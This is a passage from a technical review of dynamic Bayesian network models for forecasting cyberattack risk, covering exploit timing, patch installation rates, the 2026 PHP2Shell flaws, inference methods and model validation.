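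Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch to the first known exploitation. Google's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means exploitation came before the patch. The average covers only exploited flaws, and Kutscher, who also reports the −7 figure, doesn't say how many flaws it includes.

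A few flaws exploited long before their patches can pull the mean down, so a mean of −7 days doesn't show that attackers usually beat the patch. In one such case, a hosting company saw attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, about 64 days before the public advisory of April 2026, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). That timing doesn't fully fit other public statements. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws one day after the patch and an eighth 64 days before it. The mean is then −7.1 days, but the median is +1. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, too, evidence of the patch usually came first.

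The mean also says nothing about the typical flaw, which has no time-to-exploit at all because nobody ever exploits it.

The mean of −7 days makes zero-days hard to leave out of the model, but it can't be converted into a daily hazard. The model needs the share of exploited flaws that attackers use before the patch and the delay for the rest, and very different pairs of these values give about the same mean. If attackers exploit 30% of the flaws 30 days before the patch and the others three days after it, the mean is −6.9. If they exploit 10% of them 100 days before and the others three days after, it is −7.3. An owner who installs every patch on the day of release would avoid 70% of the exploitation in the first case and 90% in the second.

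Attacks can also become more common after the patch. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited one of them, in Microsoft SharePoint, before the patch, and three more began after it. The most dangerous days for an ordinary network may therefore come just after the patch, even when the time-to-exploit is negative.

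Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. A median is much less sensitive to cases like cPanel's, but the measured interval ends when CISA adds an entry, which can be well after the first attack.

### Patch release and installation

Recent data on patch release is limited. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date the patch for only a small share of exploited flaws, and vendors that publish dates in a machine-readable form are probably better organised than the rest. For a public flaw that still has no fix, the vendor's announced date is likely to be a better guide than any average.

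Installation has far more data. Qualys, a company that scans networks for flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion records covering four years. Each record is one case of a flaw from CISA's catalogue on one machine. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the totals for 2025: 527.3 million cases, of which organisations patched 63.7 million before CISA listed the flaw. That leaves 463.6 million open at listing, and 184 million were still open 28 days later. If every case was present on the day of listing and the hazard of installation is a constant h, then

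(1 − h)²⁸ = 184 / 463.6 = 0.397, so h = 1 − 0.397^(1/28) = 3.2% a day

The same calculation for 2024 gives 3.9% a day.

A constant hazard fits the long run badly. Abbasi puts about 47 million cases in a long tail with no near-term prospect of a patch. Treating those as never patched, and giving the others a constant hazard that still matches day 28, raises the hazard for the others to 3.9% a day:

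| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Still unpatched, one hazard for all | Still unpatched, with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | 78% |
| 28 | 40% | 40% |
| 90 | 5% | 13% |
| 180 | 0.3% | 10% |

The two versions are nearly the same for the first month but differ greatly over a long deployment. A DBN can represent the long tail with a node that marks a machine as neglected and keeps the same value in every time slice.

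Organisations take longer to fix a flaw on all their machines than on one. CyberScoop reports that organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. If ten machines each had an independent 3.2% daily chance of getting the patch, the chance that all ten had it by day 43 would be only 6%. An attacker who needs just one of the ten can exploit the flaw until the last machine is patched.

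Qualys's customers pay for scanning and probably patch faster than other organisations, and they have reason to prioritise flaws in CISA's catalogue. The 3.2% is therefore probably too high for an ordinary flaw at an ordinary company. It also applies only after a flaw is listed, when attackers have usually already started exploiting it.

Abbasi, whose employer sells tools for fixing flaws, argues that defenders worked no less hard in 2025 but had more to do. The totals support this, since cases rose 78% in a year and the number closed by day 28 rose about 59%. If Abbasi is right, a surge of new flaws also slows patching, so the arrival rate and the installation hazard aren't independent. A model that varies them separately will understate the chance of a very bad year.

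### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Here are the main events, in UTC where a time is given, with the node that each one changes:

- 2024: A PHP developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody found a way to exploit it. This is discovery, for which the model has no node.
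- 11 August 2026: The security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI separately reported the same cause. Attack code now existed in private, so the public-attack-code node stayed at "no".
- 17 October: The first known attempt at exploitation took place, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports. No node changed, but the attempt was evidence that somebody outside the group preparing the fix might have attack code.
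- 20 October, about 15:00: The flaws' identifiers leaked, and PHP's maintainers warned users that evening. The disclosure node changed to "yes", although the technical details were not yet public.
- 21 October, 03:02: Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began to filter out attacks, according to Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*. This lowered the chance that an attacker could reach the machines behind its filters.
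- 21 October: PHP's maintainers released the fixes, a day ahead of plan. The patch-released node changed to "yes".
- 21 October: Owners took hundreds of websites offline, as Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reports. For those sites, "attacker can reach the machine" changed to "no" until they came back.
- 26 October: CISA added the flaws to its catalogue. No node changed, but this is where Qualys's clock starts.
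- 28 October, 05:14: An attacker took over a decoy server run by the monitoring company GreyNoise, the first success in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). The same day, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls. The foothold node changed to "yes" on those machines.

The patch-installed node changed at a different time on each machine. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that owners spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. The largest hosting companies had a head start because the plan was to get fixes to them before the public release, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). The usual rule that nobody can install a patch before its release would be wrong for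 their machines.

The public-attack-code node should record whether working code is public, which somebody has to test. In the second week, Sanabria, who writes about security, judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked, while Calif and another firm kept working ones private. A script that set the node to "yes" whenever it found an exploit in a public collection would have raised the hazard too early.

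These flaws also show how much the choice of clock matters:

| From the patch on 21 October to | Days |
|---|---|
| the first known attempt | −4 |
| the first related activity that GreyNoise saw | 0 |
| the listing in CISA's catalogue | +5 |
| the first success against a GreyNoise decoy | +7 |

The number of exploitation attempts is a poor guide to the number of successes. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not yet seen any succeed.

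Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction. Defenders had filtered traffic, taken sites offline and patched some of the largest hosts early, so the lack of mass break-ins doesn't show what the hazard would have been for a server left online and unpatched. A hazard estimate from this case should therefore count only the days on which a machine was both reachable and unpatched.

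### What AI has changed so far

The timing of AI-assisted discovery is unusually clear in the PHP case. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC reporter Joe Tidy as saying that the suspicion from 2024 had not produced a workable attack until researchers used AI models to find one. Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported the attack 12 days later. This is one case, and the audit also brought in outside specialists, who might have found the attack without AI.

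The fix took much longer, at 71 days from Calif's report to the release. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person works on every patch. Another PHP flaw became public on 23 October, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, found that its fix was still in preparation 27 days later. Neither delay suggests that AI has sped up repair as much as discovery, although the maintainers had few people and the first fix was unusually hard to make without breaking other software.

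The evidence on the speed of exploit development is mixed, but AI seems to have brought attempts forward more than successes. Greig quotes an analyst who saw attackers using AI-written tools on the day of the release, without success at that point. The first success against a GreyNoise decoy came a week later. However, one research team told reporters that it had built a working PHP exploit in less than a day, though it is unclear whether AI helped.

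ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Verizon found attackers now need hours where they once needed months. However, Kutscher says Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, so AI shouldn't be credited with the whole fall in time-to-exploit. Installation slowed in 2025, but those figures predate the tools of 2026. Until newer figures appear, it seems reasonable to raise the exploit hazard above its 2025 level and leave the installation hazard unchanged.

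### Letting the rates drift

A forecast that uses today's rates for 18 months assumes that they will stop changing. Take the earlier machine that gets one new flaw every 30 days, each with a 2.4% chance of leading to compromise. Counting only future flaws, the chance of compromise is:

| Arrival rate | Over 100 days | Over 540 days |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 8% | 35% |
| doubles every year | 9% | 53% |
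| halves every year | 7% | 24% |

Drift in the rate hardly matters over 100 days, but over 540 days it matters as much as most other choices in the model. If the rate is equally likely to double or halve, the average is 39%, slightly above the figure for a steady rate, because doubling adds more flaws than halving removes.

A DBN can include drift by adding a node for the level of the rate, with values such as half today's rate, today's rate and twice today's rate. The table for new flaws then depends on that node. Each day the level usually stays the same, with a small chance of moving to a neighbouring value. A chance of 1 in 365 means one move a year on average, and a chance of zero means the level is unknown but never changes, as in the previous section. The patch-installation table can depend on the same node, so that a surge of flaws also slows patching.

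Extending a recent trend in a straight line is riskier. Qualys's customers patched faster each year from 2022 to 2024. A trend line would have predicted further improvement in 2025, but patching slowed to its 2023 level. It is safer to let the rate rise or fall, and to favour one direction only where several sources agree on it, as they do for the number of exploited flaws.

Recent data describes current conditions better, but there is less of it. If exploited flaws arrive independently, chance typically moves a yearly count by about its square root. Rapid7's count rose by 75 to 146 in 2025. The square root of 146 is about 12, so the increase is far too large to be chance, and 2025 alone is a better guide than the two-year average of about 108. For a single organisation that went from 11 exploited flaws to 16, the increase of 5 could easily be chance, so it would do better to combine several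 years of its own records with figures from similar organisations.

One extreme value can shift a mean much more than a count. Google counted 127 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025. If that year's mean time-to-exploit rests on about that many flaws, a single flaw that attackers had used for about two years before its patch could account for the whole change from −1 day to −7. The fall from 63 days is much too large for one such flaw to explain.

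The newest data is also biased towards fast exploitation. A report published in March can't include a flaw patched in December that attackers first exploit in July, so the latest group of flaws looks quicker to exploit than it will turn out to be. Comparing every year's flaws over the same period after the patch, such as the first 90 days, removes this distortion but leaves out the slow cases.

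## How is such a model computed, and when is a repeated static model enough?

Once a DBN has its tables and rates, software can use it for filtering, prediction and smoothing. Filtering estimates the present state from the evidence so far, which a security team would use to judge whether an intruder is inside now. Prediction carries that estimate forward to a future date, to judge whether an intruder will be there next week. Smoothing revises the estimate for an earlier day using later evidence, to judge when the intruder probably got in.

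### One server and one alert

Suppose an unpatched server starts with no intruder. As in the earlier foothold table, an intruder gets in with probability 5% a day and, once inside, loses the foothold with probability 2% a day. The server's sensor raises an alert with probability 40% on a day when an intruder is present and 2% on a day when none is. In this example, the sensor raises no alert on the first two days and raises one on the third.

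Filtering takes two steps a day. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper first presented in 1998, give them for any number of states. The first step predicts today's state s′ from yesterday's estimate, and the second updates the prediction with today's observation:

predicted(s′) = Σₛ estimate(s) × P(s′ | s)

updated(s′) = predicted(s′) × P(observation | s′) / Σᵣ predicted(r) × P(observation | r)

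At the end of day 2, the chance that an intruder is present is 5.0%. The prediction for day 3 is 0.050 × 0.98 + 0.950 × 0.05 = 0.096. The alert then raises it to

0.096 × 0.40 / (0.096 × 0.40 + 0.904 × 0.02) = 0.68

| Day | Predicted | Sensor | Updated | Smoothed after day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | quiet | 3.1% | 13% |
| 2 | 7.9% | quiet | 5.0% | 35% |
| 3 | 9.6% | alert | 68% | 68% |

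Smoothing produces the last column by working backwards. An alert on day 3 would be about 39% likely if an intruder had been present on day 2, and 3.9% likely if the server had been clean. Weighting the 5.0% by those two figures gives 35%.

The same calculation gives the probable date of entry. If an intruder is on the server on day 3, the chances that they got in on days 1, 2 and 3 are 20%, 31% and 49%. Without the two quiet days, the three chances would be almost equal. This helps investigators decide how far back to search and which backup to trust. A copy of the server made on the evening of day 1 has an 87% chance of being clean.

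For prediction, the software repeats the first step and skips the second, since there are no observations of the future. If nobody patches the server, the chance of an intruder a week later is 69%. If the administrator installs the patch on the evening of the alert, the chance is still 59%, because the intruder is probably already inside. To compute a cumulative probability, the modeller adds the node for "goal reached so far" and runs the same steps.

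### Why the calculation grows

Exact filtering has to keep a probability for every possible combination of node states, and n yes-or-no nodes have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten nodes have 1,024 and 20 have about a million. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues calculate in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* that a full probability table for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory.

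Computing probabilities in a static network usually doesn't require the full joint probability table. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the junction tree algorithm, which groups closely connected nodes and passes probabilities between the groups. It can handle attack graphs with hundreds of nodes because nodes far apart in the graph are often independent once the nodes between them are known.

Much of that independence is lost over time. Suppose an intruder can spread from a mail server to a file server and a build server. On day 1 the states of the three servers are independent. On day 2, finding the file server compromised makes it more likely that the mail server was compromised the day before, and therefore that the build server is compromised now. In an example from Boyen and Koller, the variables start out independent and each has only a few connections, yet all are correlated by the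 third slice, or by the second if the network includes a sensor.

### What researchers have solved exactly

*Optimal Detection for Bayesian Attack Graphs under Uncertainty in Monitoring and Reimaging* (Kazeminajafabadi, Ghoreishi and Imani, 2024) applies exact filtering to a graph of 10 nodes. The transition matrix has a row and a column for each of the 1,024 states, so the computation grows with 2²ⁿ, where n is the number of nodes. At 20 nodes, the matrix would have about a trillion entries.

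In the main experiments, monitoring misses a compromise 20% of the time, and reinstalling a machine fails to remove the intruder 20% of the time. Monitoring more machines improves detection, and accuracy levels off after six or seven steps. Detection is most accurate when the defender never reinstalls anything, because every machine is soon compromised and stays compromised, so high accuracy doesn't mean the network is safe. The detector classifies a machine as compromised only when the probability of compromise exceeds 50%. This rule minimises the expected number of wrong answers, but a defender protecting something an intruder can copy would want to act at a much lower probability.

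An earlier study by Kazeminajafabadi and Imani, *Optimal monitoring and attack detection of networks modeled by Bayesian attack graphs* (2023), also uses a 10-node graph and adds a rule for monitoring more machines when the expected error exceeds a chosen limit. Their *Optimal Joint Defense and Monitoring for Networks Security under Uncertainty* (2024) extends the approach to choosing defensive actions. The growth problem remains in *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), which uses the same kind of matrix for a team of sensing devices. The matrix doubles in both dimensions with every device added.

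Ruling out most of the states can reduce the computation further. In *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2015) allow only monotone states, in which an attacker who holds any gain also holds the earlier gains it depends on. Their example graph has 20 nodes. If 20 nodes formed a simple chain, this restriction would cut about a million states to 21. However, the model can't represent an intruder who keeps access to the database after the defender has cleaned the machine they came through, which is a common result of a backdoor.

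In *Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2019), the defender handles large graphs by sampling possible futures from the current estimate only, instead of working out the best action for every estimate that could arise. Miehling and colleagues add that some conclusions, such as which machine is a bottleneck for many attack routes, depend little on the exact probabilities.

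### Splitting the network into groups

Boyen and Koller's remedy is to accept a small error in every slice. The software divides the nodes into groups, runs the predict and update steps, then stores only the probabilities within each group, as if the groups were independent. For 20 two-state nodes in four groups of five, it stores 4 × 32 = 128 numbers instead of about a million.

Boyen and Koller tested this approximation on two networks, neither about security. On a model of motorway traffic with ten nodes in two groups of five, it took 0.11 seconds per time slice instead of 1.72. On a model of a water purification plant, it took 0.19 seconds instead of 6.02. The average error was 0.0007 for the traffic model and 0.006 for the water model, measured as relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When they grouped the traffic model's nodes without regard to its structure,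 the average error rose to 0.13.

Boyen and Koller prove that the errors do not keep building up over hundreds of slices, provided the system has enough randomness. If each slice adds an error of at most ε, the expected total never exceeds ε/γ, where γ is the mixing rate, the smallest overlap between the next-day probabilities from any two starting states. In the example, a clean server has a 95% chance of being clean the next day and a 5% chance of being compromised. For a compromised server, the chances are 2% and 98%. The overlap is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so the expected total stays below about 14ε.

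This guarantee often fails for the models in the previous sections. A node that never changes its value, such as the intruder's type or whether a capable attacker exists, has no overlap, so γ is zero and the bound is infinite. A "goal reached so far" node is nearly as bad because it never returns to "no".

The effect can be substantial. In the earlier example, two unpatched machines share a flaw, and there is a 20% chance that public attack code exists throughout the month. The exact chance that an attacker compromises at least one machine is 55%, but the software gives 66% if it stores the attack-code node and the two machines as three separate groups. This estimate is too high because each day a machine survives is evidence that the code doesn't exist, and the approximation discards that evidence before the next day.

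When only a few nodes keep their values, the modeller can easily repair the model by running it once for each value, here with the code and without it, and averaging the results. This gives the exact 55%, because the two machines are independent once the status of the code is fixed. Each additional yes-or-no node of this kind doubles the number of runs, so five such nodes need 32 runs.

### Simulation and rare events

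Plain Monte Carlo simulation avoids the table of states. The computer simulates one complete history by drawing a random result from each probability table, repeats this many times, and calculates the share of histories in which the attacker reaches the goal. This estimate is right on average but has random error. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel, 2021) gives the standard error as √(P(1 − P)/N), where N is the number of runs and P is the true probability.

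For a rare compromise, the error has to be small compared with P itself. A standard error of a tenth of P requires (1 − P) / (0.01 × P) runs:

| True chance of compromise | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 999,900 |

The runs in the third row take less than two minutes at a millisecond each. Comparing two designs can take many more runs. If a new firewall rule lowers the risk from 0.10% to 0.09%, the modeller needs about 760,000 independent runs of each version before the difference is twice its standard error.

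Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The modeller raises the probability of the rare step in the simulation and gives each success less weight to compensate. If a single step with a 0.1% chance causes the compromise, raising that chance to 10% and counting each success as one hundredth gives the same precision with 900 runs. Choosing which probabilities to raise is harder in a long chain of steps, and a poor choice can increase the error.

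Evidence also makes simulation harder, because discarding every run that disagrees with the sensor records leaves too few runs. Only about 5% would match the three days of the server example, and almost none would match a 90-day log. When Matthews and colleagues tried this method on a 200-node static graph, the computation timed out with more than three pieces of evidence. They recommend likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed variables at their recorded values and weights each run by how probable the evidence was in that run. It worked on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, with a tolerance of ±0.04 for each node at that size. That is accurate enough to tell a 40% risk from a 10% risk, but not to measure a risk of 0.1%.

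Each run's weight is the product of its weights in every slice, so after many slices a few runs can hold nearly all the weight. A particle filter prevents this by resampling in each slice. It keeps perhaps 1,000 simulated copies of the network, moves each one forward a day, weights it by the day's evidence, and draws 1,000 new copies in proportion to the weights. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) uses a particle filter because the network in CAGE-2, a standard test for automated defenders, has too many states for exact filtering.

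A particle filter can lose unlikely possibilities. If the chance that a capable attacker exists is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 independently drawn copies contains one. In that case, no later copy will contain one either, because this node keeps its value, and no alert can raise the estimate above zero. As with groups, the remedy is to run the model separately with and without the attacker.

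### Other kinds of model

Some of these difficulties come from the DBN format, and other formats have different ones. The continuous-time Bayesian network, described earlier, has no time slices. A stochastic activity network represents a system as tokens that move between places when timed activities finish. Vache, Kaâniche and Nicomette used one for their life-cycle model. An attack simulation language, such as the Meta Attack Language, lets an expert describe once how attackers can move through each type of component. Software then builds the attack graph for a particular system, draws a random time for each step and finds the quickest route to the goal.

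| Model | Easy to represent | Hard to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | daily evidence; unknowns that several machines share | fast and slow events together; waits of a fixed length |
| Continuous-time Bayesian network | events at any moment; fast and slow events together; cycles | waits whose hazard changes with time |
| Stochastic activity network | waits of almost any kind; queues, such as machines awaiting a patch | updating on alerts |
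| Attack simulation language | large systems made of standard parts; time to reach a goal | eviction; updating on alerts |

A stochastic activity network suits an organisation that wants to know how many administrators it needs to keep up with patches. A DBN is better for combining a forecast with a stream of alerts.

A defender who distrusts all the rates can use a model without probabilities. Miehling and colleagues describe one that tracks only which states are possible and prepares for the worst of them. It needs fewer assumptions, but it is harder to compute and tends to be too cautious. An attacker could exploit that caution by setting off alarms until the defender shuts down its own services.

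### The case for recomputing

Muñoz-González and colleagues doubt that a dynamic model is worthwhile. In the 2015 paper and in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), they argue that the probabilities of exploiting flaws change over days or weeks, slowly enough to treat them as constant during an analysis. They therefore consider it better to recompute a static network when something changes. For example, when researchers disclose a new flaw, software generates a new graph.

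The 2016 paper saves computing time by using loopy belief propagation, in which nodes repeatedly exchange estimates with their neighbours until the estimates settle. On graphs with thousands of nodes, the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the root mean squared error stays below 0.03. Matthews and colleagues object that the method isn't guaranteed to settle on the right value. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already argued that the input probabilities are rough anyway and that defenders mostly use the results to set priorities.

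Recomputation also works well during an attack. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) recalculates the probabilities for every machine whenever a sensor raises an alert. It can even handle sudden changes such as the PHP leak if somebody enters the new facts promptly, so the speed of change is not the main weakness of a static model.

The main weakness of a repeated static model is that each calculation starts from the beginning. The attacker in the earlier example has a 5% daily chance of taking a file server, then a 10% daily chance of taking the database from there, with a 20% daily chance of being evicted from the file server first. A static network gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% every day. Combining these results over 30 days as if they were hazards gives 14%. The DBN gives 33%, because an attacker who takes the file server on Monday can still be there on Thursday. The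 daily figures are correct for an attack that starts and finishes on the same day, but most of the cumulative risk comes from slower attacks.

An administrator could use yesterday's foothold probabilities as the starting point for today's calculation. That would recover much of the difference, but it would turn the static network into a DBN that uses Boyen and Koller's approximation with each machine in its own group. A forecast also needs a rule for how the flaws and patches will change, which recomputation doesn't supply.

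Which model is enough depends on the decision:

| Question | Is a repeated static network enough? |
|---|---|
| Which flaw should we fix first today? | Yes |
| Where should we look after this morning's alert? | Usually, if the attack began recently |
| Should we rebuild a server that we patched last week? | No, because someone may have got in before the patch |
| How long can this patch wait? | No, because the risk builds up over the delay |
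| What is the chance of a theft by the end of the year? | No |

For the first question, Matthews and colleagues calculate the chance that an attacker reaches the goal with a flaw present and with it absent, then subtract the second from the first. In their example of a small company, the difference is 0.78 for the flaw on the database server and only 0.02 for the web server's permission to connect to the database. That gap is wide enough for an administrator to act on without knowing any dates.

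The two models can also be used together. A static network of the whole organisation can identify the few machines that most routes to the goal pass through, and a DBN can then track only those machines. With 12 yes-or-no nodes, the DBN has 4,096 states, few enough for exact filtering every day. It still needs a small background hazard to account for the omitted routes, or its forecast will be too low.

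## Have the predictions been tested?

Three kinds of evidence can support a model like this. A worked illustration applies it to an example network with numbers the authors chose, which shows only that the method runs. A laboratory test tries it against attacks on machines researchers set up for the purpose. A comparison with real compromises checks dated forecasts for working organisations against what attackers later did. Only this comparison can show whether compromises forecast at 5% probability happen about 5% of the time.

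None of the models of attacks over time described so far has reached that stage, and neither have newer ones. Cerotti, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Graph driven Discrete Event Simulation for Security Assessment in Power Systems*, train a DBN on simulated attacks because utilities rarely share data on real incidents. They report high predictive accuracy, but only on attacks from a simulator they built. Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System*, models the control system of Chinese high-speed trains. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, simulate a contest between an attacker and a defender who chooses what to patch. *Dynamic Risk Assessment by Bayesian Attack Graphs and Process Mining*, from 2026, uses a laboratory network.

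| Evidence | Models that include time |
|---|---|
| Worked illustration, or simulation with assumed rates | Frigault and colleagues; McQueen and colleagues; Vache and colleagues; Abraham and Nair; Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues; Perone and colleagues; Zhang; Jiang and colleagues; Cerotti and colleagues; *VulnGym* |
| Test on a laboratory network | *Dynamic Risk Assessment by Bayesian Attack Graphs and Process Mining* |
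| Forecasts compared with real compromises | none |

The word "experiment" in a paper isn't enough to determine which row the paper belongs in. For example, the "extensive experimental evaluation" in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* measures computing time and memory on synthetic graphs.

### A laboratory test of detection

The process-mining researchers set up several machines with known flaws on different subnets and sent them both ordinary traffic and simulated attacks. Process mining reconstructs typical sequences of events from activity records. Here it is used to characterise malicious traffic and provide evidence that someone is exploiting a particular flaw. The software uses this evidence to update the probability tables of a Bayesian attack graph, which changes the probability that the attacker has compromised the system. The researchers report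 that the method effectively detects active exploitation.

That is evidence about filtering, which estimates the present state. It provides little evidence about prediction, because the researchers decided when the attacks would happen. The detection result also needs care outside the laboratory, because alarms are less reliable when attacks are rarer. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and the researchers attack on half of the days, an alarm is correct about 99% of the time. On a network that attackers exploit on one day in 1,000, an alarm from the same detector is correct only about 9% of the time. A laboratory can measure the detection and false alarm rates, but the frequency of real attacks has to come from another source.

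*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, describes two other ways of checking a model. Probabilities from the Malcoda system tracked intrusion alerts in a virtual company network, and CySeMoL's developers compared that system's estimates with the judgment of security professionals. Both checks can expose an implausible model, but undetected intruders set off no alerts, and experts have little more data on yearly risk than the modellers do.

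### A railway model compared with itself

In Zhang's model, risk spreads in steps between servers, printers, radio equipment and signalling computers. Zhang assigned all the rates, such as the 90% of its risk that each device carries over from one step to the next.

The baseline is another version of the same model. Only one of the two versions assumes that the fail-safe design of the interlocking computer, which controls points and signals, also slows attacks. After 120 steps, the whole system is at risk without this protection, while the score stays at or below 0.6 with it. Zhang says that the slower spread matches the real system and shows that the model is correct. But Zhang represented the protection by setting the relevant probability of spreading to 0.001, so the spread was bound to be slower.

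The model also ranks attacks. Raising the assumed level of wireless attacks from 1 to 10 moves the system's score from 0.460 to 0.476, while the same change for network attacks on the central control offices moves it by only 0.00000003. Zhang concludes that wireless attacks deserve more attention. However, the system's score is an average over nine components that don't include any of the five central devices. An attack on the central offices affects the score only if it spreads to the trackside, so much of the ranking comes from how Zhang defined the score.

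None of this gives a risk over calendar time. The steps have no set length, so 120 of them could span five days or four months. Some inputs that the paper writes as probabilities also equal 2, so the outputs are scores and can't be read as probabilities.

### Two red teams against a static graph

The most informative test so far examined an attack graph that doesn't model time or probabilities. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) fed the results of a vulnerability scan into MulVAL, a widely used program for building attack graphs. Two teams of security specialists then spent two days attacking 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, using only public tools and exploits. Scripts imitated office workers who opened every attachment.

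| MulVAL's forecast for full control | Machines | Fully compromised |
|---|---|---|
| possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take a machine that MulVAL had predicted they couldn't take as one it had predicted they could. In all 34 cases where they took a machine despite MulVAL's prediction, the scanner had missed the flaw they used. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven of those predictions, because MulVAL assumes that a remote attack gives only ordinary user access, never full control. When Sommestad and Sandström overrode that assumption too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes. But if they counted any level of access as a compromise, it also predicted success against the vast majority of the machines that the teams never took.

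The test may understate MulVAL's accuracy. A machine that nobody compromised in two days might have been compromised on the third, so the 74 wrong "possible" forecasts could partly reflect a lack of time or luck. That doesn't explain the 34 machines that were compromised despite "impossible" forecasts. The networks were also more out of date than a typical company's, though Sommestad and Sandström argue that well-known flaws should have made the forecasts easier.

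The test is relevant to DBNs because one built from the same scan would have the same gaps, and better daily rates can't make up for a step missing from the graph. The test doesn't measure yearly risk, however, since the attackers were certain to come and had a fixed 48 hours.

### When attackers change their route

Records of past attacks show which flaws attackers chose when others were also available. Jiang and colleagues describe two attackers for their simulation. One follows a fixed five-stage script based on a campaign by the hacking group APT3, and each stage uses a particular flaw. The other keeps an estimate of what the defender has patched and looks for a new route when one fails.

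Replaying the script can misrank patching rules. A rule that happens to patch any one of the five flaws stops the whole attack and gets full credit for a patch that a real attacker might go around. This is a reason to use an adaptive attacker, but Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the effect, since they don't report separate results for the script.

A DBN with fixed exploit rates can make the same mistake. Suppose attackers have been getting into a company through flaw A at a rate of 0.9% a day and through flaw B at 0.1% a day. B is nearly as easy to exploit, but attackers have rarely needed it. The company can either patch A or add an access control that stops half of all attacks through either flaw. If the company patches A, attackers will move to B and succeed at a rate of 0.8% a day.

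| Option | 90-day risk with fixed rates | 90-day risk if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 60% | 60% |
| patch A | 9% | 51% |
| add the access control | 36% | 36% |

Patching A looks much better than the alternative if exploitation rates are fixed, but it is the worse choice if attackers switch to another flaw. The fix is to model how often attackers try each flaw separately from how often an attempt works, and to let the rate of attempts depend on which patches are installed. Estimating these separately requires data on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

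The simulation compares five patching rules on a small network of office, public and industrial machines, with 100 runs for each rule. The proposed rule adjusts its priorities as the attack unfolds, and it prevented all compromises in 21% of runs. A simpler rule that protects the most valuable machines first did so in 11%, and the other three in 6% or 7%. The gap between 21% and 11% is only about two standard errors. Patching also cost nearly twice as much under the proposed rule as under the simpler one. The paper's measure of net value subtracts that cost, and the simpler rule scores higher on it, at $168,505 to $168,244. The proposed rule also learned its priorities in the same simulated environment, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who behaves differently.

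### What a fair test would involve

In a fair test, the modeller would first freeze the model and all its inputs as they stood on a set date. An exploit date corrected later would give the model information that wasn't available that day. The model would then estimate each organisation's chance of a clearly defined event, such as an intruder gaining full control of the main database within 90 days or a year.

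The modeller should fit the rates on earlier years and test them on later ones. Splitting the organisations at random within the same year would make the test too easy, because a model could learn about a flaw like PHP2Shell from one company and then "predict" it at another. Investigators would also have to search every organisation equally hard, without knowing the forecasts. If they searched harder where the forecasts were high, they would find more intruders there and make the model look better than it is.

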